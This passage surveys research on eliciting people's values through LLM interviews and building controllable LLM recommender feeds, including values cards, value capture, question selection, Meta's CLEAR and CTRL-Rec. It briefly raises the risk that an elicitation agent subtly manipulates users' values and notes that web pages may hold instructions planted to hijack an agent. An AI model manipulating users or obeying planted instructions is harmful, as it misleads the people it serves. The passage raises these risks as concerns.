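A third approach starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give the example of choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. Wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects something the person cherishes, while needing it to be open is only a practical condition.

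They call anything a person pays attention to when choosing an "attentional policy". A policy is "constitutive" if the person regards attending to it as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together. On this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether their own words feel true as they speak.

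People rarely talk this way unprompted, so an LLM interviews them and writes the result on a "values card". If someone offers a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects. If they get stuck, it asks about a time they lived by the value, or about someone they admire. Joan might begin with "politics should be civil", then recall that the complaint about the car park annoyed her but was worth reading. Her card might say:

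> **Keeping an eye on the council**
> - Decisions that will change how people in town live
> - Figures she can check for herself
> - Arguments on the other side that are better than she expected
> - Chances to turn up, write in or vote

The card describes what makes a report worth Joan's time, so an agent could apply it to a hospital closure she has never mentioned. Edelman and colleagues call structured records like this "thick models of value". They want these models to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. That is a serious limitation for a recommender, because much of what people want from a feed is a matter of taste. Neither the canal boat nor celebrity gossip belongs on Joan's card, so a feed built from cards alone might be worthy but rather dull.

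Klingefjord and colleagues tried the interview on 500 Americans, who discussed how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice on whether to have an abortion. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. People whose opening message seemed ideological were as satisfied as the rest.

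The results suggest ordinary people can do this. But the participants were choosing values for a chatbot that would advise strangers, and nobody used the cards to select a feed. GPT-4 also wrote the cards, and agreeing with a well-written card is easier than writing one. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

A system can also combine numbers and words. *From Weights to Words* (2026) converts what a numerical preference model has inferred into short sentences that a person can edit. To build a stock of these sentences, an LLM is given two items, simulates a large and varied group of people choosing between them, and writes general preferences that could explain each choice. A taste for irreverent humour counts as a preference, but wanting better acting doesn't, because almost everyone would share that judgement of quality.

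### Value collapse

Writing down what someone values can also change what they value. In the philosopher Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024), a couple on holiday in Europe refuse to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. Nguyen argues that this happens when someone with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, often a number. The simpler version then dominates their reasoning, and they don't adjust it to their own circumstances. This may be voluntary, since people buy Fitbits for the motivation.

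Edelman and colleagues worry that AI assistants could cause a similar drift, from the many things people care about to thin objectives that are easy to optimise. They call this "value collapse", an idea they credit to Nguyen. It can also happen inside a company, where a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a working recommender must eventually commit to specific measures of broad ideas such as safety, which gives the people who define those measures considerable influence.

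Suppose Joan's agent tells her each week what share of her feed was free of insults. The figure climbs from 80% to 98%, and she is pleased. She would still say she wants to know what the council is doing, but she now judges the feed by its percentage. That percentage would reach 100% if the feed never mentioned the council. Nguyen calls this "application capture", in which people describe their values as before but apply them using someone else's measure.

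Value capture doesn't require a number. In the short definition that Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes from an interview with Nguyen, the simplified version of a value is only "typically" quantified. Nguyen's paper adds that people who are still working out their values may adopt a ready-made one as a shortcut. A chatbot could provide one in a fluent sentence.

Nguyen thinks simple measures are harmless if people keep checking them against what they really care about. Someone might count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel better and change the target if they don't. An agent could schedule the same kind of review for Joan's profile, asking how her evenings have been before it shows her any percentage.

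### Why people struggle to answer

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term "articulation gap" for people's difficulty in foreseeing which choices will matter when they describe a feed. Until they see unwanted posts, someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not think to say how much sarcasm is too much, and someone who wants new research may not think to say how far it can be from their own field.

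Popowski and colleagues connect the gap to two findings in psychology. One is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step. The other is the planning fallacy, in which people plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong. Joan feels she knows exactly what "without personal insults" means, but she hasn't considered satire, or an old insult that a reporter quotes to condemn it.

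People can break rules they have just written. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked participants what counts as a valid email address. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu".

That participant probably had a view and described it badly, but sometimes people may have no settled view to describe. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recount in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had shown that people can choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately, which is called a preference reversal. If Joan did this with two posts,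 a system that asked her to choose and a system that asked her to rate would build different feeds, even though both followed her answers.

Wording has a similar effect. People choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. In the most extreme case, people have no opinion but answer because they want to be cooperative. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what looked like random replies.

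Ghafouri and colleagues studied the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. In two public datasets, they found that inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their errors did not cancel out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. A personal profile has even less protection from such errors, because it depends on one person's answers, which can't be averaged with anyone else's.

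They do not conclude that all stated preferences are meaningless. People often have stable views about clear differences in quality, and even a constructed preference carries some information about what matters to the person. Joan's dislike of jokes about a councillor's looks is probably stable, but her views on how much national politics belongs in a local feed may well depend on how the agent asks.

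### The reference interview

Librarians have long dealt with requests that don't state what the person needs. Someone who asks where the law books are may have a landlord who won't return a deposit. Pointing to the shelf answers the question but doesn't help much. In a reference interview, the librarian treats the first request as provisional, asks what the person is trying to do, and rewords the request with them until it fits their need.

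Popowski and colleagues draw on two theories from information science to explain why this works. In the first, an information need develops in stages, from a vague sense that something is missing, to a clear statement, to a request reshaped to suit what the person thinks the library can supply. In the second, people have to describe a gap in their knowledge while they still have it. Both theories apply to feeds. Joan may ask for "fewer political posts" because she has seen a button for that, when she actually wants better ones.

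Popowski and colleagues therefore had an LLM interview people about the purpose of a feed, then its topics, then the qualities that make a post welcome or unwelcome. In an experiment with 400 people, more participants preferred the resulting feed than preferred one built from their own description. Unlike the library patron trying to recover a deposit, who can tell whether the book helped, a person reading a feed for pleasure has no comparable way to tell whether the feed helped, and may change their mind about its purpose along the way.

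### Choosing the next question

A system can calculate which question is a good one to ask, whereas a librarian relies on experience. Suppose Joan's agent has assigned a probability to each of four guesses about what she wants and is choosing between two yes/no questions.

| Possible profile | Probability | "Do you still want to read about the council?" | "Do you enjoy the insults?" |
|---|---|---|---|
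| Council news without insults | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| A rest from all politics | 0.3 | No | No |
| National politics instead of local | 0.2 | No | No |
| The rows as they are, but not at bedtime | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For profiles with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

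For the four profiles, the entropy H is about 1.85 bits. A question's expected information gain is H minus the average entropy remaining after the answer.

The question about the council is equally likely to get a yes or a no. After a yes, the two remaining profiles have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. After a no, they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.85 bits, which is 1 bit lower than before the question and the largest reduction a yes/no question can give.

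The question about insults has a 10% chance of a yes, which would identify Joan's profile. The more likely answer, a no, would leave three profiles and 1.53 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty remaining after the question is therefore 1.38 bits, so the expected gain is only about 0.47 bits. The agent should ask about the council first.

This assumes that each profile fixes Joan's answer, which real people don't guarantee. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use an equivalent formula that allows for unreliable answers:

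gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the profile)

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even given the right profile. If Joan had a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer about the council, perhaps because a yes sounds public-spirited, the gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.53. Choudhury and colleagues give the extreme case of a system meant to learn someone's taste in films that asks for their favourite ice cream. The gain is zero, because knowing the person's taste in films would not make the answer easier to predict. A method that looked only for unpredictable answers would still favour the question, because the answer is very hard to predict.

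The calculation also has two limits that more accurate arithmetic would not fix. It gives equal weight to every distinction between profiles, even when the profiles would produce almost the same feed. And if none of the four profiles fits Joan, the agent will become steadily more confident in a wrong one.

### What happens when language models ask the questions

Li and colleagues started the field in 2023 with generative active task elicitation, in which an LLM writes its own questions and adapts them to earlier answers. Earlier systems could choose which examples to show a person, but only from a fixed pool. People could also write a prompt, but then had to anticipate everything themselves.

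The researchers tested three kinds of question. The model could invent an example, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and ask the participant to judge it, or it could ask yes/no or open-ended questions. They assigned each of 388 participants to one of these or to a comparison method. The tasks included predicting which articles a person would want to read. After five minutes of elicitation, the participants judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements.

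The questions did better than prompts participants wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes/no questions scored higher than the prompts every time, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. The gains were modest, the groups had 20 to 30 people, and five minutes is too short to show how people would feel about answering such questions every week.

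Li and colleagues also checked whether the conversations had changed people's preferences. They found no difference in how often people said yes to each test case after talking to the model and after writing a prompt. This suggests that the conversations didn't cause large shifts in a common direction, but individual shifts could have cancelled out, or writing a prompt could have caused the same changes.

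Later work has tried to choose questions more systematically. Choudhury and colleagues have an LLM propose possible answers and discard any that conflict with what the person has already said. The LLM then suggests several questions, and the system asks the one with the highest expected information gain. When GPT-4o guessed animals in 20 Questions, this method raised its success rate from 45% to 93%. Without the step that discards contradictory answers, the success rate fell to 25%.

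The improvement was smaller for tastes in films, where the system asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. Another LLM simulated each of the 200 users from a paragraph about that user's tastes, and also rated the recommendations. Each simulated user therefore had a complete and stable preference before the first question. The experiment tests how well a system can find a preference that already exists, but it leaves out the preferences people construct as they answer, which are harder to elicit.

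Even a good method depends on which questions the model generates. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) measured how LLMs rank information they might seek next, and found that each model has its own tendencies. Two agents built on different models might therefore ask Joan about different things, even with the same instructions. Edelman and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that choosing a few questions from infinitely many already requires some theory of value. For instance, to find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind would reveal it.

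People also differ in how much they want to be asked. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) showed Americans real messages to a chatbot with three possible replies: a direct answer, a routine question about the task, and a question that showed curiosity. Participants often preferred the direct answer, even though the messages had been chosen because they seemed to invite a question, for example because the writer was unsure or faced a dilemma. They welcomed questions most when someone wanted advice or was doing creative work or research. That suggests Joan might enjoy discussing why her evenings go badly but resent a question about every video.

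*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that asks users how its AI-generated interface should work, found that reactions to the questions varied more between people than between tasks. Participants also began to form preferences about how the software should ask. The researchers gave three of them a longer trial of at least six sessions each and showed them a profile of how they liked to be questioned. An agent may also need to learn how each user likes to be questioned, though three people are too few to support a general rule.

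### When the conversation helps to form the value

Participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial reported that they left with a better idea of what mattered to them. This is a benefit of a good interview, but it makes the result hard to check, because the interview may have helped form the values it recorded. If Joan had no settled view about council news before the agent asked, there is no earlier view to compare her card with.

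Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. An agent could test Joan's profile for all four. Li and colleagues' experiment tested little of this, because it compared predictions with judgements people made minutes later. But John and Shelley's devotion to their step counts would probably pass all four tests. Stability shows that a person has a value now, but not whether they got it in a way they should welcome.

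Asking Joan whether she endorses the profile doesn't settle this either. Edelman and colleagues warn that users may be satisfied because the elicitation succeeded or because they were subtly manipulated, and that there is no clear way to tell which.

Taylor's work suggests a more demanding test, which is whether the new value corrects a mistake or omission in the old one. Joan could explain why "figures she can check" improves on "politics should be civil", because civility alone would have excluded the car park complaint. But a persuasive system could supply her with that explanation along with the value. Klingefjord and colleagues applied Taylor's idea by asking participants whether people in short stories had become wiser by moving from one value to another. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, however, and the researchers acknowledge that their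 method is open to bias from the model.

Suppose, too, that a different agent had interviewed her, asked about her neighbours first, and produced a card about belonging to the town. She might endorse that card as warmly and explain what it added just as well. Her feed would open with the canal boat instead of the car park vote. If both interviewers were honest and neither led her, it is hard to say why either card would be wrong. Correct elicitation might then depend on how the conversation went, such as whether the agent offered real alternatives and let her reject them. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to reliably tell genuine help with such reflection from subtle manipulation.

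## From conversation to content: how the systems are built

Whichever description of Joan an interview produces, the system still has to find posts that fit it. Suppose she types "calm, sourced news about my town". An ordinary feed has no setting for this. A keyword search might find posts that name the town, but "calm" describes a tone, and "sourced" means that a reader could trace where the claims came from. Software can check the sourcing only by examining the post and perhaps following its links.

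### One request through the loop

Meta's engineers have described two systems that handle requests like this. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) presents an editable list of interests that steers recommendations on Instagram and Facebook. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a conversational system, part of which the engineers tested on live traffic. Joan's request could pass through a combination of the two.

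Suppose an agent first asks whether a councillor's opinion piece would count as sourced, and Joan says it would if it linked to the figures. Her answer becomes a line in her profile: "Joan wants calm news about her town that shows its sources, including opinion if it links to evidence." Shape Your Feed merges each new line with the old ones by removing duplicates, strengthening interests that recur, deleting contradictory entries and adding related interests. The added interests need checking, because an LLM might add regional crime based on her interest in town news, even though Joan never mentioned crime.

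CLEAR then looks for candidates in four ways. It searches for the words of the interest and for rewordings suited to the user. It looks for items similar to those in the user's history that support the interest, and for items whose numerical representation is close to that of the interest. A generative model can also propose items. A new request may have no history behind it, so at first most candidates come from the word search or from comparing numerical representations. CLEAR adds all these candidates to those the ordinary recommender has already gathered.

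A small model checks that each candidate from these searches is about the interest. Shape Your Feed also removes posts that match something the user dislikes, including the insults. It ranks the remaining posts by combining a score for how well each post fits the profile with a score for how likely the user is to engage with it.

Each of the top posts comes with a short explanation, such as "Because you asked for more town news", but this may not be the real reason it was shown. A post chosen for engagement can happen to fit a request, so CLEAR keeps separate records of where a candidate post came from and which interest it matches. An accurate explanation would have to use both records.

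Joan's new feed includes a police report of a burglary, which is calm and sourced but not what she meant. She tells the agent, which adds "no crime reports" to her profile. CLEAR stores a user's own edits separately from its inferences, and the edits take priority until the user changes them. If Joan later clicks on a burglary story, the click can't override her edit, though the engagement part of the ranking will still learn from it.

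### What breaks when a component is missing

Lazar and colleagues argue that an LLM-based recommender needs at least four components: a preference record that the user can inspect and correct, a record of what the feed has already shown, a source of candidates, and a reasoning step that uses the other three to rank items. Meta's experiments suggest what goes wrong when each one is missing.

Without an editable preference record, a system has to rely on behaviour. Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to check 7,261 interests that CLEAR had inferred, and the users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed but weren't interested in. Joan's angry evenings would produce this kind of mistake, and she could correct it only if she could see the interests the system had inferred.

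A system that keeps no record of what it has shown can flood the feed with repeats. Seven reports of the same car park vote may all fit Joan's request, and the system needs a record of the first six to identify the seventh as too many. CLEAR keeps a running count of how often a user has recently seen content on each interest, and holds back interests with a high count. In a six-day randomised test, updating the count in real time and adjusting how strongly CLEAR held interests back reduced Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%, compared with a daily count.

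To test how much the source of candidates mattered, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned Instagram users to versions of the system with progressively more layers removed. They measured how often a newly added interest led to at least one matching video the same day. Removing the ranking boost for new interests lowered this rate by 8.7 percentage points. Also removing reserved places at the top of the feed lowered it by another 11.1 points, and then removing the dedicated search for candidates lowered it by 13.7 more. The size of each drop might have been different if the layers had been removed in another order, but better ranking alone was clearly not enough. One matching video is also a lenient measure of success, and even the full system failed to provide one for about a fifth of new interests.

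An existing ranker can't easily replace the reasoning step. Xu, Qi and colleagues compared posts that matched users' profiles with posts that did not. The existing ranker's predicted chance that a user would press "Show less" was almost the same for both groups, with 90th percentiles of 0.208 and 0.199.

In a live experiment lasting several months, some users saw feedback buttons with reasons that an LLM had written for each post, but their clicks didn't affect the ranking. These users clicked the buttons but dismissed and disliked posts about as often as before. When the full system acted on the feedback, dismissals fell by 1.7% and dislikes by 2.7%. The experiment covered only the buttons, so it doesn't show how well typed requests or conversations would work.

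People may still not enjoy what they asked for. Instagram users who had added an interest liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched it, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. This may be the familiar gap between stated and revealed preferences, or the matching videos may have been worse. The comparison was not an experiment, so it can't separate the two explanations.

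### CTRL-Rec: adding a sentence to the score

Meta's systems surround an existing ranker with a lot of extra machinery. CTRL-Rec, the method that Carroll and colleagues developed, makes a simpler change by adding one term to the score:

score(u,i,r) = score_base(u,i) + w_control · v(u,i,r)

Here score_base is the usual weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and other signals, and r is the text of the request. The new term, v(u,i,r), estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i given that request, and w_control is the weight on that estimate. A platform could choose the weight itself or let users adjust it.

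The difficulty is computing v for every item. An LLM could judge each item against "calm, sourced news about my town", but a platform with ten million items would need ten million judgements for that one request, and another ten million if Joan changed the wording. Carroll and colleagues use an LLM to make such judgements during training, then train less compute-intensive models to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

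The researchers built their training set from MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. One LLM summarised the films. Another wrote requests that MovieLens users might make, ranging from "need something short" to a request for 1990s horror films without zombies. A third rated from 1 to 5 how well randomly chosen films met each request. The researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so an even split between 4 and 5 produced a score of 4.5. This process generated 220,000 simulated preferences.

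Two embedding models then learned to reproduce the scores. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. One model, f, produces an embedding of the user and the request, and the other, g, produces an embedding of the item. Training adjusts them until

v(u,i,r) ≈ f(u,r)ᵀg(i)

The right-hand side multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. If each list had only two numbers, a request of (0.9, 0.5) and an item of (0.8, 0.4) would give 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. Real embeddings are much longer, and usually no single number in them stands for "calm".

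The platform can compute g(i) for every item in advance. When Joan types a request, it computes f(u,r) once and multiplies it by each g(i), with no further LLM calls. Carroll and colleagues estimate that for ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, this would be at least 100 million times more efficient than asking an LLM about each item. The method needs little enough computation to use in candidate generation as well as ranking, so the platform could find the council's minutes even if Joan's past clicks would have kept them off the shortlist.

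### A worked example with four posts

In practice, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking the items twice, once by engagement and once by the request, and combining the two ranks:

combined rank = (1 − w) × engagement rank + w × request rank

The item with the lowest result comes first. For Joan's request, with invented ranks, two different weights would give these results:

| Post | Engagement rank | Request rank | Combined, w = 0.25 | Combined, w = 0.75 |
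|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the council | 1 | 4 | 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75 | 0.25 + 3.00 = 3.25 |
| Neighbour's canal boat | 2 | 3 | 1.50 + 0.75 = 2.25 | 0.50 + 2.25 = 2.75 |
| Report on the car park vote | 3 | 1 | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 |
| Council minutes | 4 | 2 | 3.00 + 0.50 = 3.50 | 1.00 + 1.50 = 2.50 |

At a weight of 0.25, the posts stay in their engagement order, and Joan would think the system had ignored her. At 0.75, the report comes first and the insult last.

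Carroll and colleagues suspect that raw scores worked less well because the two kinds of score are spread out differently. Suppose the engagement scores of the four posts, from top to bottom, were 0.68, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, while their request scores were 0.50, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.55. Blending these numbers at a weight of 0.75 would still put the insult first, because the request scores hardly differ. Ranks avoid this problem but lose information, because the best match is always one place ahead of the second best, whether it is slightly or far better.

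The effect of the weight also depends on the number of items. Carroll and colleagues set it to 0.995 in their user study. Engagement can still affect the results at that weight, because MovieLens contains about 87,000 films and a gap of 1,000 places in the engagement ranking counts as much as a gap of about five places in the request ranking.

### The reachability test

Carroll and colleagues tested how far a person can move their feed by writing requests. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and tried to make one user's top ten films resemble the other's. They compared the feeds mainly by the similarity of their average embeddings.

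In one condition, a program searched for the combination of genre and decade filters that brought the feed closest to the target. In the other, an LLM acting as the user could also write requests. It wrote a request based on the current feed and the target, then used the result to try again, up to three times for each set of starting filters. The researchers kept the best attempt.

Filters alone closed most of the gap between users with very different feeds. Adding requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% for the most similar pairs and by up to about 45% for more distant pairs. The number of films in common also generally rose, with an exception among the distant pairs.

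This shows what the controls can do when used skilfully. The simulated user could see its target feed and had several tries at describing it, whereas Joan has only a rough idea of a better feed and may stop after one try. The films were also mostly well known, so the LLMs' training data probably covered them. Carroll and colleagues also tried the method with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, but they have not tested it on a stream of new posts. The method also cannot handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as half town news and half light entertainment.

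### Agents on the user's side

With CTRL-Rec, the platform still owns the models and the stock of items. Other researchers have designed agents that belong to the user and deal with platforms on the user's behalf.

An early example is RAH ("Recommender system, Assistant, and Human"), which Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described in *RAH! & RecSys-Assistant-Human* and built with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The assistant guesses a user's tastes from their reaction to an item, then tests the guess by using it to predict that same reaction. If the prediction is wrong, it works out why and revises the guess. It uses what it has learned to filter recommendations and to send likes and dislikes to the platform on the user's behalf.

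Shu and colleagues created assistants for 1,000 Amazon customers and added the assistants' reactions to the training data of seven conventional recommenders. All seven then predicted the customers' real choices better. The researchers also describe how an assistant could protect the privacy of someone who likes a book about overcoming depression. It would "like" psychology textbooks too, so that the platform might mistake the reader for a psychologist, and hide the textbooks that the platform then recommended. Whoever runs the assistant would still know what the reader really liked. All the tests used past data, so nobody has seen how people or platforms would respond to such an assistant.

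iAgent, which Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) present in *InstructAgent*, puts more weight on what the user asks for at the moment. It takes a platform's list, reads the user's instruction, looks up background knowledge if needed, and reorders the list using a memory built from that user's history alone. It then checks that the new list contains the same items as the old one, because LLMs sometimes invent items. The check reduced such errors at least twentyfold.

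Across four datasets, iAgent's ranking scores were 16.6% higher on average than those of the next best method. But each list had only ten items, one that the user had chosen and nine picked at random, and an LLM wrote the instructions based on users' reviews. iAgent was also good at moving advertisements down the list, but these were items from a different field, such as a film in a list of books, which are much easier to spot than a paid placement for another book. Like any re-ranker, iAgent can't add items that the platform left out, such as town news.

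Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, go further by separating the profile from the provider of the content. Joan's agent would keep a list of interests in plain language, each with a weight, on her own device or in a private space online. Any provider could convert its articles into embeddings with a shared model. The agent would send out an embedding of Joan's profile, and each provider would return the articles closest to it. An article's score is

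score(c) = Σ w_k · sim(d_k, c)

where d_k is one of the interests, w_k is its weight, and sim measures how close the interest and the article are. If Joan gave "town decisions" a weight of 0.6 and "canals" 0.4, an article about closing a lock might have similarities of 0.5 and 0.9. Its score would be 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66.

The shared model needs no records of anyone's behaviour. An LLM reads sample articles and suggests interests that might lead someone to each one, and the model learns to place each article near the interests suggested for it. The agent drafts the profile from the user's history in a similar way, then rewrites it up to ten times and keeps the version that best predicts which articles the user clicked.

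Providers never receive the reading history, but the profile's embedding still reveals some information. Every provider has the shared model, so one could probably work out which interests lie close to the embedding. Li, Van den Burg and colleagues haven't yet tested a profile with more than one provider. Their profiles also can't record dislikes, so Joan could ask for town news but couldn't exclude crime reports.

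*Position* (2026), which names iAgent as its closest precursor, argues that users' agents should let them control where evidence comes from and what each source learns about them, as well as the order of a list.

### Are natural-language profiles accurate?

*SteerEval* (2026) reports that in most studies, recommenders based on readable profiles are about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate. They may be especially useful for new users, who have no history to learn from. But people can't easily tell how well a profile will work by reading it. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which the profiles that people found most representative were only slightly more likely to work well.

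In September 2026, a reproduction of an influential early result raised a more serious problem. Ramos and colleagues reported in 2024 that profiles written by an LLM from people's reviews could compete with matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns a list of numbers for each user and item. Lazar and colleagues cite this result in their case for LLM recommenders. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated the work and found much the same accuracy, then gave the models a harder test using Amazon reviews of films and television.

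| Method | What it learns to predict | Ordering items the user had reviewed (1 = perfect) | Finding a chosen item among 99 others (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language profile | Ratings | 0.945 | 0.542 |
| Matrix factorisation | Ratings | 0.948 | 0.547 |
| Most popular items | Nothing personal | 0.898 | 0.697 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Which items a user chooses | Not reported | 0.806 |

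In the original test, the models only had to rank items that each person had already chosen and reviewed. In the harder test, they had to pick out one such item from among 99 others that the person had never interacted with. The profile model did barely better than chance there, and worse than recommending popular items.

Editing the profile barely shifted the recommendations toward the new preferences. When Mamie and van den Bergh replaced a taste for romantic comedies with one for crime and mystery thrillers, the model's predicted ratings rose slightly for romance, action and crime films alike. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

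Mamie and van den Bergh trace the failure to the training data, which contained only films that people had chosen to watch. Because the data had no examples of a mismatch between a person and a film, the model mostly learned how generous each person's ratings were and how well people rated each film. The researchers think that training on mismatches would probably make edits work, but they did not try this with a profile model.

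Li, Van den Burg and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their news data included articles that people saw but didn't click. Their agent scored a clicked article above an unclicked one 76.9% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the best rival method. The edits also affected recommendations. After the researchers added an interest to 100 users' profiles, 88% received related news, and after they deleted one, 15% still did. They don't report how many would have received such news without the edit, so the size of the effect is unclear.

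In CLEAR, removing the layers that act on a new interest cut same-day matches by 33.5 percentage points, so edits clearly affect what the system recommends. Unwanted interests are harder to remove. Compared with CLEAR's usual filter, a method that also ranked similar posts lower cut the share of rejected interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and 24% after 28 days.

These accuracy tests also have a more basic limitation, because they reward a profile for predicting what people clicked, bought or rated. "Joan enjoys arguments about the council" would probably predict her clicks better than "Joan wants calm, sourced news about her town", so an agent that keeps the most predictive wording could well choose the first. A profile written in plain language is readable, but it doesn't necessarily record her considered preferences.

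### What it costs to run

Lazar and colleagues concede that LLMs are less efficient than conventional recommenders, which engineers have refined for two decades, but expect the gap to close as computing gets cheaper. So far, designers have mostly reduced computing costs by using LLMs less often or choosing smaller ones.

Guo and colleagues compared models for writing interest profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general model from Google, cost about 216 times as much to run as a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Meta's specialised model of that size did slightly better than Gemini on the first ten interests, but Gemini's full profiles were better. CLEAR also saves work by labelling each distinct interest once for all users. If a thousand people want news about canals, it checks once whether "canals" is a sensitive topic.

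Shape Your Feed must work faster, because its LLM scores posts while the user waits. Scoring the whole list in one pass takes about a third of a second, but most of this happens in parallel with other work and adds very little to the overall delay. Xu, Qi and colleagues chose a model with 8 billion parameters because one with 1 billion was much less accurate and one with 70 billion was too slow and needed too much memory. On hand-labelled posts, the chosen model still missed about a quarter of those that matched a user's profile.

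Personal agents can't share work so easily. Suppose an agent reads 500 posts a day for Joan, at about 300 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). That is 150,000 tokens a day, which is manageable. If ten million people had such agents, the agents would process 1.5 trillion tokens a day, and many would read the same posts. A platform could read each post once and store the result. Li, Van den Burg and colleagues' AAMAS design, named after the conference where they presented it, gets part of this saving because providers embed each article once for all users.

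### Finding candidates without a central index

The same economics favour a central index, a single searchable store of everything an agent might recommend, so Lazar and colleagues worry that candidate generation could bring back central power. They suggest that small models on people's own devices could make a rough shortlist for stronger models to refine. They add that even a central index would be less powerful than a platform, because agents could take over most of a platform's other functions.

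A small model can only shortlist posts it can reach, though. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent collect candidates from every platform its user has joined and rank them together. This removes the need for a single index, but each platform still decides what to offer, so if none offers the council's minutes, the agent won't find them there.

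In Li, Van den Burg and colleagues' system, each provider searches its own articles, so there is no central index. But the system still relies on a central model to define which articles are close to which interests, and someone has to maintain that model. If it placed angry campaign posts close to "town news", every agent would receive them. Providers also compute the embeddings of their own articles, which gives them another way to mislead agents. Agents could guard against this by reading the articles before showing them, but that would take more computation.

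Open networks avoid part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues mention Bonsai, for example, which uses LLMs to build custom feeds on Bluesky. To find content outside such networks, an agent has to search the web, where some pages may contain instructions planted to hijack it.

How much an agent needs a large index depends on the request. If Joan wanted calm, sourced news about one town, an agent could check the council's website, two local newspapers and a dozen community groups every morning, and she could add to the list. If she asked for something to make her laugh, the right video could be almost anywhere, and an agent without a large index would have little to guide its search.

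## Randomised and controlled comparisons of the resulting feeds

A recommender can faithfully follow a person's description of what they want and still produce a feed they dislike, because people leave out things that turn out to matter to them. Advocates of interviewing users expect it to bring out those things. To test whether interviews improve feeds, researchers have to make feeds with and without an interview and ask people to judge both.

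### An interview against a written description

Popowski and colleagues ran an experiment with 400 Americans who regularly used X. Each participant thought of several kinds of feed they might enjoy, picked one, and described the posts they wanted to see in it. This unaided description was the baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned about 200 people to each of two ways of producing a second description.

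One group talked to an interviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-5. It first asked about the feed's purpose, such as whether posts should mainly give practical advice, break news or offer analysis. It then asked about topics, including related ones, so someone who wanted posts about food might also have to decide about kitchen gadgets and restaurant gossip. Finally, it asked about qualities that make a post welcome or unwelcome, such as how sharp a joke may be. The interviewer asked one question at a time, usually with examples, and after each answer the participant rated how much the preference mattered, from mild to essential. The model then turned the conversation into a specification, which the participant could correct.

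The other group wrote a second description alone. Their instructions covered much the same points: what the feed was for, which topics they wanted, how they wanted to feel while using it, and what to prioritise or avoid. People might do better on a second attempt or after a reminder of what to think about, so this group shows how much those two things help without an interviewer.

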